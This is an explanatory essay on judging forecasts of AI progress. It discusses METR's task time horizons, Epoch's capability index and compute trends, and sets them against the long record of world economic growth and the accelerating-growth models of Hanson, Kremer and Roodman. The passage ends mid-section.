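# Judging extrapolations of AI progress by the record of past exponential trends

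## What it means to extrapolate a trend, and which AI trends are in question

Extrapolating a trend means forecasting by assuming that a quantity will keep changing as it has so far. The forecaster plots past values against time, fits a line or curve to them, and extends it to read off a future value. The method doesn't require a theory of why the quantity grows, which makes it easy to use but is also the usual reason people distrust it.

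Trend extrapolation is now disputed in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). One side extends a line on a chart of AI capability and predicts, often within a few years, machines that do months of skilled work unaided. The dispute intensified in November 2026, after METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, reported that development at the AI company Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quoted the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

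Critics of these extrapolations answer that nothing grows exponentially for long. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives their slogan as "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". It concedes that this is technically true, since every process eventually meets a limit, but disputes the assumption that AI has already reached one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* attributes the repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness". Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, places himself among those who see AI as a normal technology and prefer to watch market indicators. He quotes a critic who thinks the steep rise of several capability measures "suggests very short timelines".

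### Doubling times and the shapes of growth

If a quantity grows by a factor r over T years, its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln r

where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction ln r / ln 2 counts the doublings, and the formula shares out the years among them. A quantity that grows eightfold in six years has doubled three times, once every two years.

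Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. With a rate k and a starting value a, the size at time t is S = a·e^(kt). Taking logarithms gives ln S = ln a + kt, which is the equation of a straight line. Exponential growth therefore plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the axis represent equal multiplications (1 to 10 is as far as 10 to 100). A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

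In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises, so doubling times shrink and the line on a logarithmic chart bends upward. One kind is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate rises with the size of the quantity. Nielsen, in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015), gives the simplest version, where the rate is directly proportional to the size. Its solution is S = 1/(a − kt), where a and k are again constants. The denominator shrinks to zero at time a/k, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity can do that, so the formula must fail before then. Nielsen also warns against describing such growth by a single doubling time, because the doubling time keeps changing.

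An S-curve, sometimes called a sigmoid or logistic curve, grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Epidemics are the standard example. Total cases multiply while nearly everyone can still be infected, then grow more slowly as fewer people are left to infect. The curve stops steepening and starts to flatten at its inflection point, which on a logistic curve is at half the ceiling.

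All of these can look the same to a forecaster at the start. The table shows a hypothetical quantity that is 100 in year 0 and at first grows by 2 percent a year.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve (ceiling 1,000) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 111 | 110 | 111 |
| 10 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 20 | 149 | 148 | 167 |
| 40 | 223 | 213 | 500 |
| 49 | 266 | 248 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 739 | 506 | no value (infinite in year 50) |
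| 200 | 5,460 | 904 | no value |

In year 10 the three columns lie within 3 percent of one another. Historical data are rarely that precise. Nielsen, for example, puts independent estimates of world population between AD 400 and 1850 within about 10 percent of their averages. A forecaster who calculated a doubling time from the first ten years would get 35 years for the exponential and the S-curve and 31 for the hyperbola, and would have little reason to suspect that the curves later diverge. The exponential keeps doubling every 35 years. The hyperbola first doubles in 25 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The S-curve's first three doublings take 36, 44 and 81 years, and it never doubles a fourth time. It stays within 5 percent of the exponential for four decades, and its inflection point comes only in year 99.

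### What the AI charts measure

Most of the argument turns on three quantities, and a doubling means something different in each.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and for most of them hired professionals and timed their successful attempts. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds (pick out the shell script from four file names). One of about an hour asks for a program that converts data from one format to another, and one of eight hours for a large speed-up of a tool that tests trading strategies. The researchers then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

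probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings, in a little over six years, and the formula above gives a doubling time of about 190 days. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through all their models and got 207 days. Later estimates are shorter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months.

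When the horizon doubles, models succeed half the time on tasks that take a person twice as long as before. This does not mean that the models work alone for twice as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's reliability varies from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It always completes roughly a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never completes another third, and succeeds inconsistently on the rest.

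The scale is also based on how long tasks take a newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to make the same repairs.

Choices of this kind affect the length of the time horizon much more than its doubling time. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent makes horizons four to six times shorter but leaves the doubling time nearly unchanged, at 204 days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human timings in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in each. He also found that a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that could change the doubling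 time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, that is, standard sets of test questions. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by giving every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores through the equation

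score = σ(α × (C − D))

Models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks link those benchmarks, so a 2023 model and a 2025 model can be placed on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

The units of that scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. As an example of a three-point difference, Epoch AI lists one small version of GPT-5 at 139 and another at 142. The first solved 8 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the second solved 19 percent.

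The ECI does not grow exponentially, although people often cite it as if it did. Since September 2024 the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. The trend becomes exponential only when ECI points are converted into another measure, such as METR's time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months.

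Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out in training a model. It is a physical count with a true zero, so a doubling means twice as many operations. Kwa and colleagues cite an early estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the compute used in AI training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Compute is an input, and how much a doubling of it improves capability is a separate question. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family of models built to the same recipe. Their average slope and their conversion from capability to time horizon together imply that one doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by about half. This figure is rough, because the three model families behind the average give values from a third to two thirds.

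*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises an objection to all attempts to chart capability. It argues that "improving exponentially" is meaningful only on an interval scale, where each added unit is the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius is the same amount of "hotter". Benchmark scores may only rank models. Epoch AI treats its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but nobody has an independent measure of capability to check this against. The objection seems right about claims like "AI capability doubles every few months". It is much weaker against a forecast that a model will complete half of a given set of month-long tasks by some date, because one can test that without a unit of capability.

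### Three claims that travel together

Someone who predicts upheaval from a steep chart is usually claiming that the measured trend will continue, that the measure tracks what matters, and that the consequences will be large. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them can be true while another is false.

Whether the trend will continue is a question about the chart alone. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and estimated that it would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They treated possible changes in the trend separately from doubts about whether their tasks resemble real work, and said the two together account for most of their uncertainty, more than all the statistical noise in the data.

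Ramez Naam focuses on that second doubt in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He allows that the charts may be "narrowly correct" about benchmarks, but he estimates that AI agents inside OpenAI reach 80 percent success only on research tasks of about 16 minutes, while a horizon calculated from ECI scores is 33 times as long. The gap need not matter much to an extrapolator unless it widens, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or twenty months at four months each. Naam argues that it is widening, but his evidence from OpenAI for this covers only June to October 2026, a short period for judging a growth rate. OpenAI's own estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) do show progress, with its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rising from 23 to 46 percent between March and October.

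METR has been adding tasks that are hard to grade automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives its latest results. In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests for METR's staff to use. Newsroom America reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful.

Even if a relevant measure of AI progress keeps rising, the consequences remain uncertain. According to a later METR note by a lead researcher on the time-horizon paper, doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more labour to fix. Some work is also not worth handing to an AI unless its success rate is 98 percent or higher. On the other hand, Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out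 that a system with a one-month horizon would transform society even at 50 percent reliability. Proving that the trend must eventually flatten therefore does not show that the effects will be small, because a few more doublings might be enough to make them large. It is also possible that the trend will hold for another three years and offices will still run much as before.

Anyone who wants to judge an extrapolation, of AI or of anything else, has a series of questions to work through:

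1. How long did the quantity take to double in each stretch of its history, and how good are the data?
2. Which curve fits the whole record best, and do rival curves that fit nearly as well lead to different futures?
3. How close did earlier forecasts come when people extended a comparable trend, as they did with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip?
4. When critics called such an extension absurd, how often did events bear them out?
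5. How wide an error range do those past misses justify?
6. Do the newest data show the growth flattening, or is it too early for them to show it?
7. What drives the growth, and how long can each driver keep up its pace?
8. What forecast is left for AI after one has put the same questions to its measures?
9. Would a steep AI trend, if it lasted, make the world economy grow faster?

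## How fast world output has doubled, from antiquity to today

The output of the world economy is a good place to start measuring doubling times because few growing quantities have a longer record. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Economists who compare distant places and dates state it in international dollars, a hypothetical currency with the same buying power in every country.

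Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) covers the years 1 to 2025. It joins three sets of estimates: the economic historian Angus Maddison's for the years before 1820, those of the Maddison Project, which continues his work, for 1820 to 1990, and the World Bank's from 1990 on. Where two sets meet, the compilers keep the level of the later set and work backwards from it using the growth rates of the earlier one.

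Our World in Data's series has no values for 1913 or 1973, so the table's rows up to 1973 use totals from Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). The 1973–2000 row uses totals from Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which are based on a later edition of Maddison's estimates. The last row uses World Bank totals.

| Period | GWP at start and end (billion international dollars) | Growth factor | Growth per year | Doubling time |
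|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 103 to 117 | 1.14 | 0.01% | 5,400 years |
| 1000–1500 | 117 to 248 | 2.13 | 0.15% | 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 248 to 695 | 2.80 | 0.32% | 215 years |
| 1820–1870 | 695 to 1,113 | 1.60 | 0.9% | 74 years |
| 1870–1913 | 1,113 to 2,732 | 2.46 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 2,732 to 5,330 | 1.95 | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 5,330 to 16,024 | 3.01 | 4.9% | 14 years |
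| 1973–2000 | 16,009 to 36,806 | 2.30 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| 2000–2025 | 78,750 to 180,030 (2021 prices; all other rows 1990 prices) | 2.29 | 3.4% | 21 years |

In the row for 1500–1820, for example, output rose from $248 billion to $695 billion, so the growth factor r is 695/248 = 2.80, and its natural logarithm is 1.030. The period lasted 320 years and ln 2 is 0.693, so the doubling time is 320 × 0.693 / 1.030, or about 215 years. World output therefore doubled about one and a half times over the period.

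The price year makes little difference to a doubling time, which depends only on the ratio of two totals. The website Human Progress puts world output at the same two dates at $430 billion and $1.2 trillion in 2011 dollars. Both totals are more than 70 percent higher, yet they imply a doubling time of 216 years.

### Where the figures come from

The quality of the evidence falls sharply further up the table. For the last few decades, national statistical offices have measured output directly, and the World Bank has converted their accounts into a common currency. Even for this period, the doubling time depends a little on the method. For 2000 to 2019, it is 19 years in Roodman's series, which extends the older estimates with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund, and 20 years in the World Bank's. For the 1990s, the two figures are 23 and 25 years. They differ because the series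 weight countries by different sets of prices, and countries grow at different speeds.

The figures for 1820 to 1950 are reconstructions. Before the Second World War, only ten countries had official estimates of their national income, and Maddison judged none of those estimates suitable for his purpose. He relied instead on later scholars who had rebuilt national accounts from surviving records. He started from each country's output in 1990 and worked backwards using the growth rates those scholars had estimated. Where nobody had done such work, he used proxies, as for Bulgaria, Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia between 1870 and the 1920s.

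Maddison warns that his estimates for the centuries before 1820 rest on weaker documentation and more conjecture. The best evidence is about population. China's population registers, for instance, were kept for tax purposes and go back more than 2,000 years. The figures for income per head are mostly judgement, informed by signs such as the share of people living in towns. For the year 1, he puts income per head at $450 in China, India and western Europe, and at $400 in Japan, eastern Europe and the Americas. His estimate for China stays at exactly $600 from 1300 to 1820. He assumed that income per head in France did not grow in the second half of the seventeenth century, because of hunger crises and almost continuous war.

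Some of these judgements are disputed. Maddison puts Chinese income in 1820 at half the western European level, whereas the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the two were comparable in the late eighteenth century. If Pomeranz were right, world output in 1820 would be about a third higher. Felice's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* reports that newer research favours Maddison on this point but puts European income in 1500 above $1,000 a head, rather than his $771. This means Europe grew faster before 1500, and more slowly afterwards, than he estimated. Raising western Europe to $1,000 would change the doubling time of world output from 460 to 430 years for 1000–1500 and from 215 to 227 years for 1500–1820, making the acceleration between the two periods smaller, though still large.

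### Back to 10,000 BCE

The economist J. Bradford DeLong was the first to publish a series for world output covering a million years. DeLong (1998) multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per head. For dates before 1820, he inferred income per head from the population estimates.

Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014) reprints DeLong's reasoning. A pre-industrial population with plenty of food can roughly double every generation. Between 5000 BCE and 1345, however, the world's population grew by only 0.07 percent a year, so most people must have lived barely above subsistence. Skeletons support this, since men in pre-industrial farming societies stood about 63 inches tall on average, against 69 today. From the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with another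 $1,165 of income per head. DeLong applied that relationship to earlier population growth to estimate incomes in dollars. He acknowledged that, "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air".

Roodman objects that the relationship comes from an era when incomes were already rising above subsistence, and that it may not hold for an era when they stayed at that level. It also poorly predicted the figures Maddison later published. DeLong's method has average income rising from $404 to $494 in the first millennium, while Maddison has it falling from $467 to $453. Roodman instead assumes a constant $400 a head up to 10,000 BCE, adopts Maddison's averages for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. One defect of that rule is that it makes world income per head fall between 1300 and 1400, whereas historians think that average income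 in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land.

The doubling times that follow from the three series are:

| Period | DeLong | Roodman | Maddison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 11,000 years | 15,000 years | no estimate |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 1,100 years | 1,200 years | no estimate |
| 1000 BCE–year 1 | 650 years | 550 years | no estimate |
| 1–1000 | 1,100 years | 1,600 years | 5,400 years |
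| 1000–1500 | 680 years | 420 years | 460 years |

Almost all the growth in the early rows comes from population growth. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population in Roodman's series multiplies by 42, while income per head rises by 17 percent. DeLong also calculated a version in which income per head is constant before 1500, so output grows only as fast as population. Output in that version doubles about every 1,850 years over the same ten millennia, compared with about 1,770 years in the version he prefers. Ancient output figures are therefore best read as world population multiplied by a nearly constant income per head. Rising income per head became a major source of growth only in the modern period. In Maddison's figures, population grew about sixfold from 1820 to 2001, and income per head grew about ninefold.

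DeLong also adjusted the modern rows to account for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth in output per head since 1800 by a further four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words. This adds two doublings and cuts the average doubling time between 1820 and 2000 from 31 years to roughly 24. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because goods also improved and diversified between 800 and 1800, by an amount nobody can measure, and correcting only the later period would exaggerate the acceleration.

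All three series show that growth has not always sped up. Output grew more slowly in the first millennium than in the five centuries after it and, in the two series that go back far enough, more slowly than in the millennium before it. In Roodman's figures, world output does not grow at all between 200 and 500.

### If an early population estimate is off by a third

Early output is estimated by multiplying population by an assumed income per person, so an error of a third in population becomes an error of a third in output. If the true starting figure was a third lower, the period gains about 0.6 of a doubling, and if it was a third higher, the period loses about 0.4. This changes the doubling time only slightly over a period with five or six doublings, but greatly over the first millennium, which had less than a fifth of one doubling on Maddison's figures.

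| Period | Doubling time as estimated | If the starting population was a third lower | If it was a third higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–year 1 (Roodman) | 1,800 years | 1,600 years | 1,900 years |
| 1–1000 (Maddison) | 5,400 years | 1,300 years | none, as output shrinks |
| 1000–1500 (Maddison) | 460 years | 300 years | 740 years |
| 1500–1820 (Maddison) | 215 years | 155 years | 300 years |

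An error of this size is quite plausible. Maddison puts the population of the year 1 at 231 million, while Roodman uses an estimate of 168 million, about a quarter lower. That disagreement is the main reason the first millennium has a doubling time of 5,400 years in Maddison's series and 1,600 in Roodman's. Roodman also cites the error ranges of HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate modellers rely on: 5 percent either way for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE.

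The published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Roodman points out that their compilers have copied and adjusted one another's figures. Much of the material came from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison drew heavily on it for his estimates for years before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research document on the website of the book *What We Owe the Future*. Roodman uses the atlas directly, and DeLong took his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer, who also relied on it. DeLong himself says that the closeness of the estimates does not make them correct.

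Our World in Data rounds its totals before 1990 to the nearest million dollars "to address uncertainty". For the year 1, when the total was above a hundred billion, that is far more precise than the evidence allows. A forecaster would do better to treat the doubling time for 1–1000 as "a thousand years or more" and those for the next two periods as "a few centuries". The errors discussed here are too small to remove the contrast with the decades-long doublings after 1870, but they could change the exact order and spacing of the early doublings, which matters to anyone who fits a curve to them.

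### The acceleration and the slowdown since about 1970

The first table shows the doubling time of world output falling sharply from each period to the next between 1000 and 1913, from 460 years to 33. The two world wars and the Depression interrupted this trend. World output then grew at the fastest rate on record, tripling in 23 years.

World output has grown more slowly since the 1960s. Based on the annual totals in Roodman's series, it grew 5.0 percent a year in the 1960s, 3.8 percent in the 1970s, and 3.1 percent in both the 1980s and the 1990s. Growth recovered somewhat after 2000 but averaged only 3.2 percent a year from 2010 to 2025, according to the World Bank's figures.

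Slower population growth accounts for about half of the slowdown in world output growth. Between 1950 and 1973, population grew by 1.9 percent a year and income per head by 2.9 percent. In 2000–2025 the rates were about 1.2 and 2.2 percent. Our World in Data (2025) describes a recent rise in income per head of roughly 2 percent a year, interrupted only by the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the pandemic of 2020.

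The slowdown was also uneven. On Maddison's figures, annual growth after 1973 fell from 9.3 to 2.7 percent in Japan and from 4.8 to 2.2 percent in western Europe, and output in the former Soviet Union shrank. Growth in China and India sped up. Some of the boom before 1973 probably came from countries catching up with the richest, which a country can do only once. The United States, which was the richest country or close to it for most of the period, has grown much more steadily, averaging 1.7 percent a year per head since 1820 according to Roodman.

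How large the slowdown after 1973 looks depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. Growth from 1950 to 1973 was partly a recovery from a long stretch of war and depression. If those earlier decades are included, output doubled about every 23 or 24 years from 1913 to 1973, compared with about every 22 years from 1973 to 2025. By that measure, the doubling time has barely changed in more than a century. Either way, growth since 1973 has not continued the earlier acceleration, though it has been faster than in any period in the table before 1950.

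Someone in 1820 with perfect knowledge of the previous three centuries would have known that world output had grown by about 0.3 percent a year and had not even tripled since 1500. They could have objected to a forecast that 3.4 percent might one day be normal, because at that rate output would have multiplied more than 40,000-fold over the same period. The arithmetic would have been right, but world output has grown by more than 3 percent a year on average since 1950. A forecaster in 1973 who looked back over the doubling times since 1820 would have seen 74, 33, 38 and 14 years, and might well have expected the next to be shorter still, but the next two were 22 and 21 years.

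## Choosing a curve for ten thousand years of growth

Forecasting from doubling times requires choosing a curve to fit to them. World output took centuries to double in the Middle Ages and takes about two decades now. That change can be described as a few jumps, each from one steady growth rate to a much faster one, or as a single process in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Researchers have fitted both descriptions to much the same figures. Under the first, output could go on doubling every 15 years for decades, while under the second it becomes infinite before 2050.

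### A few steady rates, one after another

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the first description. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated world output since two million BCE as a sum of exponentials:

output = a₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + ...

Each term is a growth mode, with a starting size a and a fixed doubling time D. A mode with a short doubling time can start so small that nobody would notice it for millennia, but it gains on the slower modes, and once it overtakes them the whole economy grows at roughly its pace.

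Hanson used DeLong's output series, with newer population estimates for before 10,000 BCE. Four modes reproduced the 54 data points with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. The table shows the four modes from his May 2000 revision.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed relative to the mode before | Doublings of output it added |
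|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 150 times | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 270 times | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | 6.3 by 2000 |

For the mode before hunting, Hanson used the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. He admits that brain growth is not obviously growth in output. The last column compares output at the end of each mode's period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then.

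Hanson could not say what the 58-year mode was. He suspected that it was there only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry. He therefore tried a second version, in which an old mode x and a new mode y combine as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. The switch between modes is sharper when a is larger and very gradual when a is close to zero. Three modes were now enough, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. Farming replaced hunting sharply (a = 2.4), which makes sense if the two competed for land and labour. Industry grew in very gradually (a = 0.094) and would not overtake the older economy until 2020.

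Hanson preferred this version, which has as many adjustable numbers as the plain sum and a squared error 8.5 percent smaller. But it puts the doubling time of the industrial mode at 6.3 years instead of 15, so two quite different accounts of modern growth fit the record up to 2000 almost equally well.

Growth since 2000 provides a test of both versions. The plain sum implies that output would roughly triple between 2000 and 2025, and the gradual version implies that it would almost quadruple. The World Bank's figures show that it grew 2.3-fold. DeLong's series includes an allowance for new kinds of goods, and extending that allowance at its average pace would raise the figure to about 2.7. Both versions overshot, and the gradual version overshot by more, although it fitted the past slightly better.

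Hanson had also tested the method by using only data up to 1900 to forecast growth by 2000. The plain sum forecast 35-fold growth, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The gradual version forecast 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the switch to industry in 2060. On Maddison's totals, however, output grew only about 18-fold, and DeLong's allowance accounts for most of the difference between the two series. Hanson concluded that his method estimates the speed of a mode more reliably than its timing.

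### Drawing the next mode from the past ones

Hanson forecast the next growth mode by assuming that the transition to it would resemble past transitions in how many times output doubles under the old mode before that mode ends, and in how many times faster the new mode grows. Each past transition supplies one sample of each number.

In the plain sum, output doubles every 15 years. If the next mode were 270 times faster, the same speedup as from hunting to farming, output would double about every 20 days. The speedups from the other transitions would give doubling times of about five weeks, one year and four years. The sample dates for the change to the next mode are 1963, 2032 and 2066, or 2162 if industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did.

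The gradual version gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks for the next doubling time, which Hanson called a remarkably precise estimate. But by 2000 industry had already added 9.2 doublings, more than hunting or farming ever did, so two of the sample dates for its replacement, 1976 and 1996, had passed without any such change. The comparison with brain growth gives 2072.

Hanson then counted each mode's doublings by the growth of its own term while that term was the largest, instead of by the growth it added to the economy. This changed the dates to 2067 and 2075, with 2120 from brain growth. Neither way of counting is obviously better, but the choice moves the forecast by about eighty years. The close agreement on speed is also weak evidence because it comes from three transitions, one of which is the switch from growing brains to growing output.

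As an example of the predicted change, Hanson described a growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks that first affects growth noticeably in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. In his May 2000 text, Hanson calls a dramatic change within a century likely. In the final version, Hanson (2000) asks whether such a long history could justify the high stock prices of the time, and says only that the change "could" come.

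Hanson suggests the jumps happen because a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. It would then exist on a small scale before it showed up in world output. Scientific journals, for instance, have doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Forecasters could therefore look for a small sector that keeps growing much faster than everything around it. Finding one doesn't help much by itself because, as Hanson points out, most such sectors slow down when the size of the rest of the economy limits them.

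### Growth that speeds up with size

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offers the main alternative to separate modes. It starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a plough. More people have more ideas, and each idea can make everyone more productive. Through most of history the extra output fed more people instead of making each one richer, so population rose in step with technology. If technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to population, and population keeps step with technology, then population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its own size, and its curve is a simple hyperbola.

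Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on the world totals. Among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, illustrates the feedback with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment adds one unit to each input, doubling all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units to each input in the next generation, raising each from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

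The equation that Roodman fitted to world output Y is, in outline,

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Here s is a constant and δ allows for steady losses, such as machines wearing out. B sets how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as it is to population in Kremer's model. For any B above 0, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

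Roodman's preferred estimate, from figures for 10,000 BCE to 2019, is B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At this value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Under the fitted equation, the chance that output never becomes infinite is only about one in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding random shocks would make infinite output merely possible. The forecasts use no data from the 2020s because the paper dates from June 2020, though it was posted to the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026.

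The range of 16 years assumes that the equation is right, which Roodman also tested. For each date, he fitted the model to earlier data only, simulated many possible continuations, and checked where actual output fell among them. If the equation were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four points since 1990 were all at low percentiles. Growth was therefore faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier trend implied, and slower in recent decades, a pattern that is hard to attribute to chance.

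A little algebra shows how far recent growth has departed from the curve. Ignoring shocks and losses, the equation gives

years until infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

For output to reach infinity 28 years after 2019, it would have had to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but it had grown by less than 4 percent a year since 2000. The fitted curve passes close to actual output in 2019 but is far too steep there. With the average growth rate of 2000–2025, 3.4 percent a year, and the same B, the formula gives about 54 years, which puts infinity around 2080.

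### The date depends on the data

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* fitted accelerating growth to separate parts of DeLong's series. The table shows its results alongside those of Hanson and Roodman.

| Fit | Data used | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 0–500 | between 1700 and 2000 |
| AI Impacts | 500–1000 | about 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 1300–1950 | late twentieth century |
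| Hanson's hyperbola | 2,000,000 BCE–2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, with DeLong's series | 10,000 BCE–2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman | 10,000 BCE–2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman's preferred fit | 10,000 BCE–2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman | 1,000,000 BCE–2019 | 2041 |
| Roodman, with annual data after 1950 | 1,000,000 BCE–2019 | 2060 |

Several of these dates have passed. *1960*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, holds that the projected date never varied by more than a century or two, so a Roman economist would also have predicted the early twenty-first century. AI Impacts' fits to two neighbouring 500-year periods give dates that differ by one to four centuries. An economist who extrapolated the flat output of the years 200 to 500 would not have predicted an explosion.

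Errors in the ancient figures have a fairly small effect on the projected date. When Roodman cut the oldest figures by almost two-thirds and the later ones by progressively less, the date moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. These tests cover only errors that all run in one direction, but they suggest that most of the uncertainty about the date comes from elsewhere.

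Newer data have a much larger effect. Roodman's model predicted infinity in 2031 when fitted to data up to 2000, and in 2047 when fitted to data up to 2019. The predicted explosion was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. If growth had followed the earlier curve, it would have been only 12 years away by then.

When Roodman started his model a million years in the past, it gave a 98 percent chance that the human economy would never take off. He suggests that one set of constants may not fit the periods both before and after language evolved, which is partly why he prefers to start in 10,000 BCE.

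### One jump, or a long acceleration

Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data can support any particular curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he looked for evidence that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming to the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined archaeological datasets that he believed no economist had analysed, and the best-grounded data he found were weakly in tension with the hypothesis.

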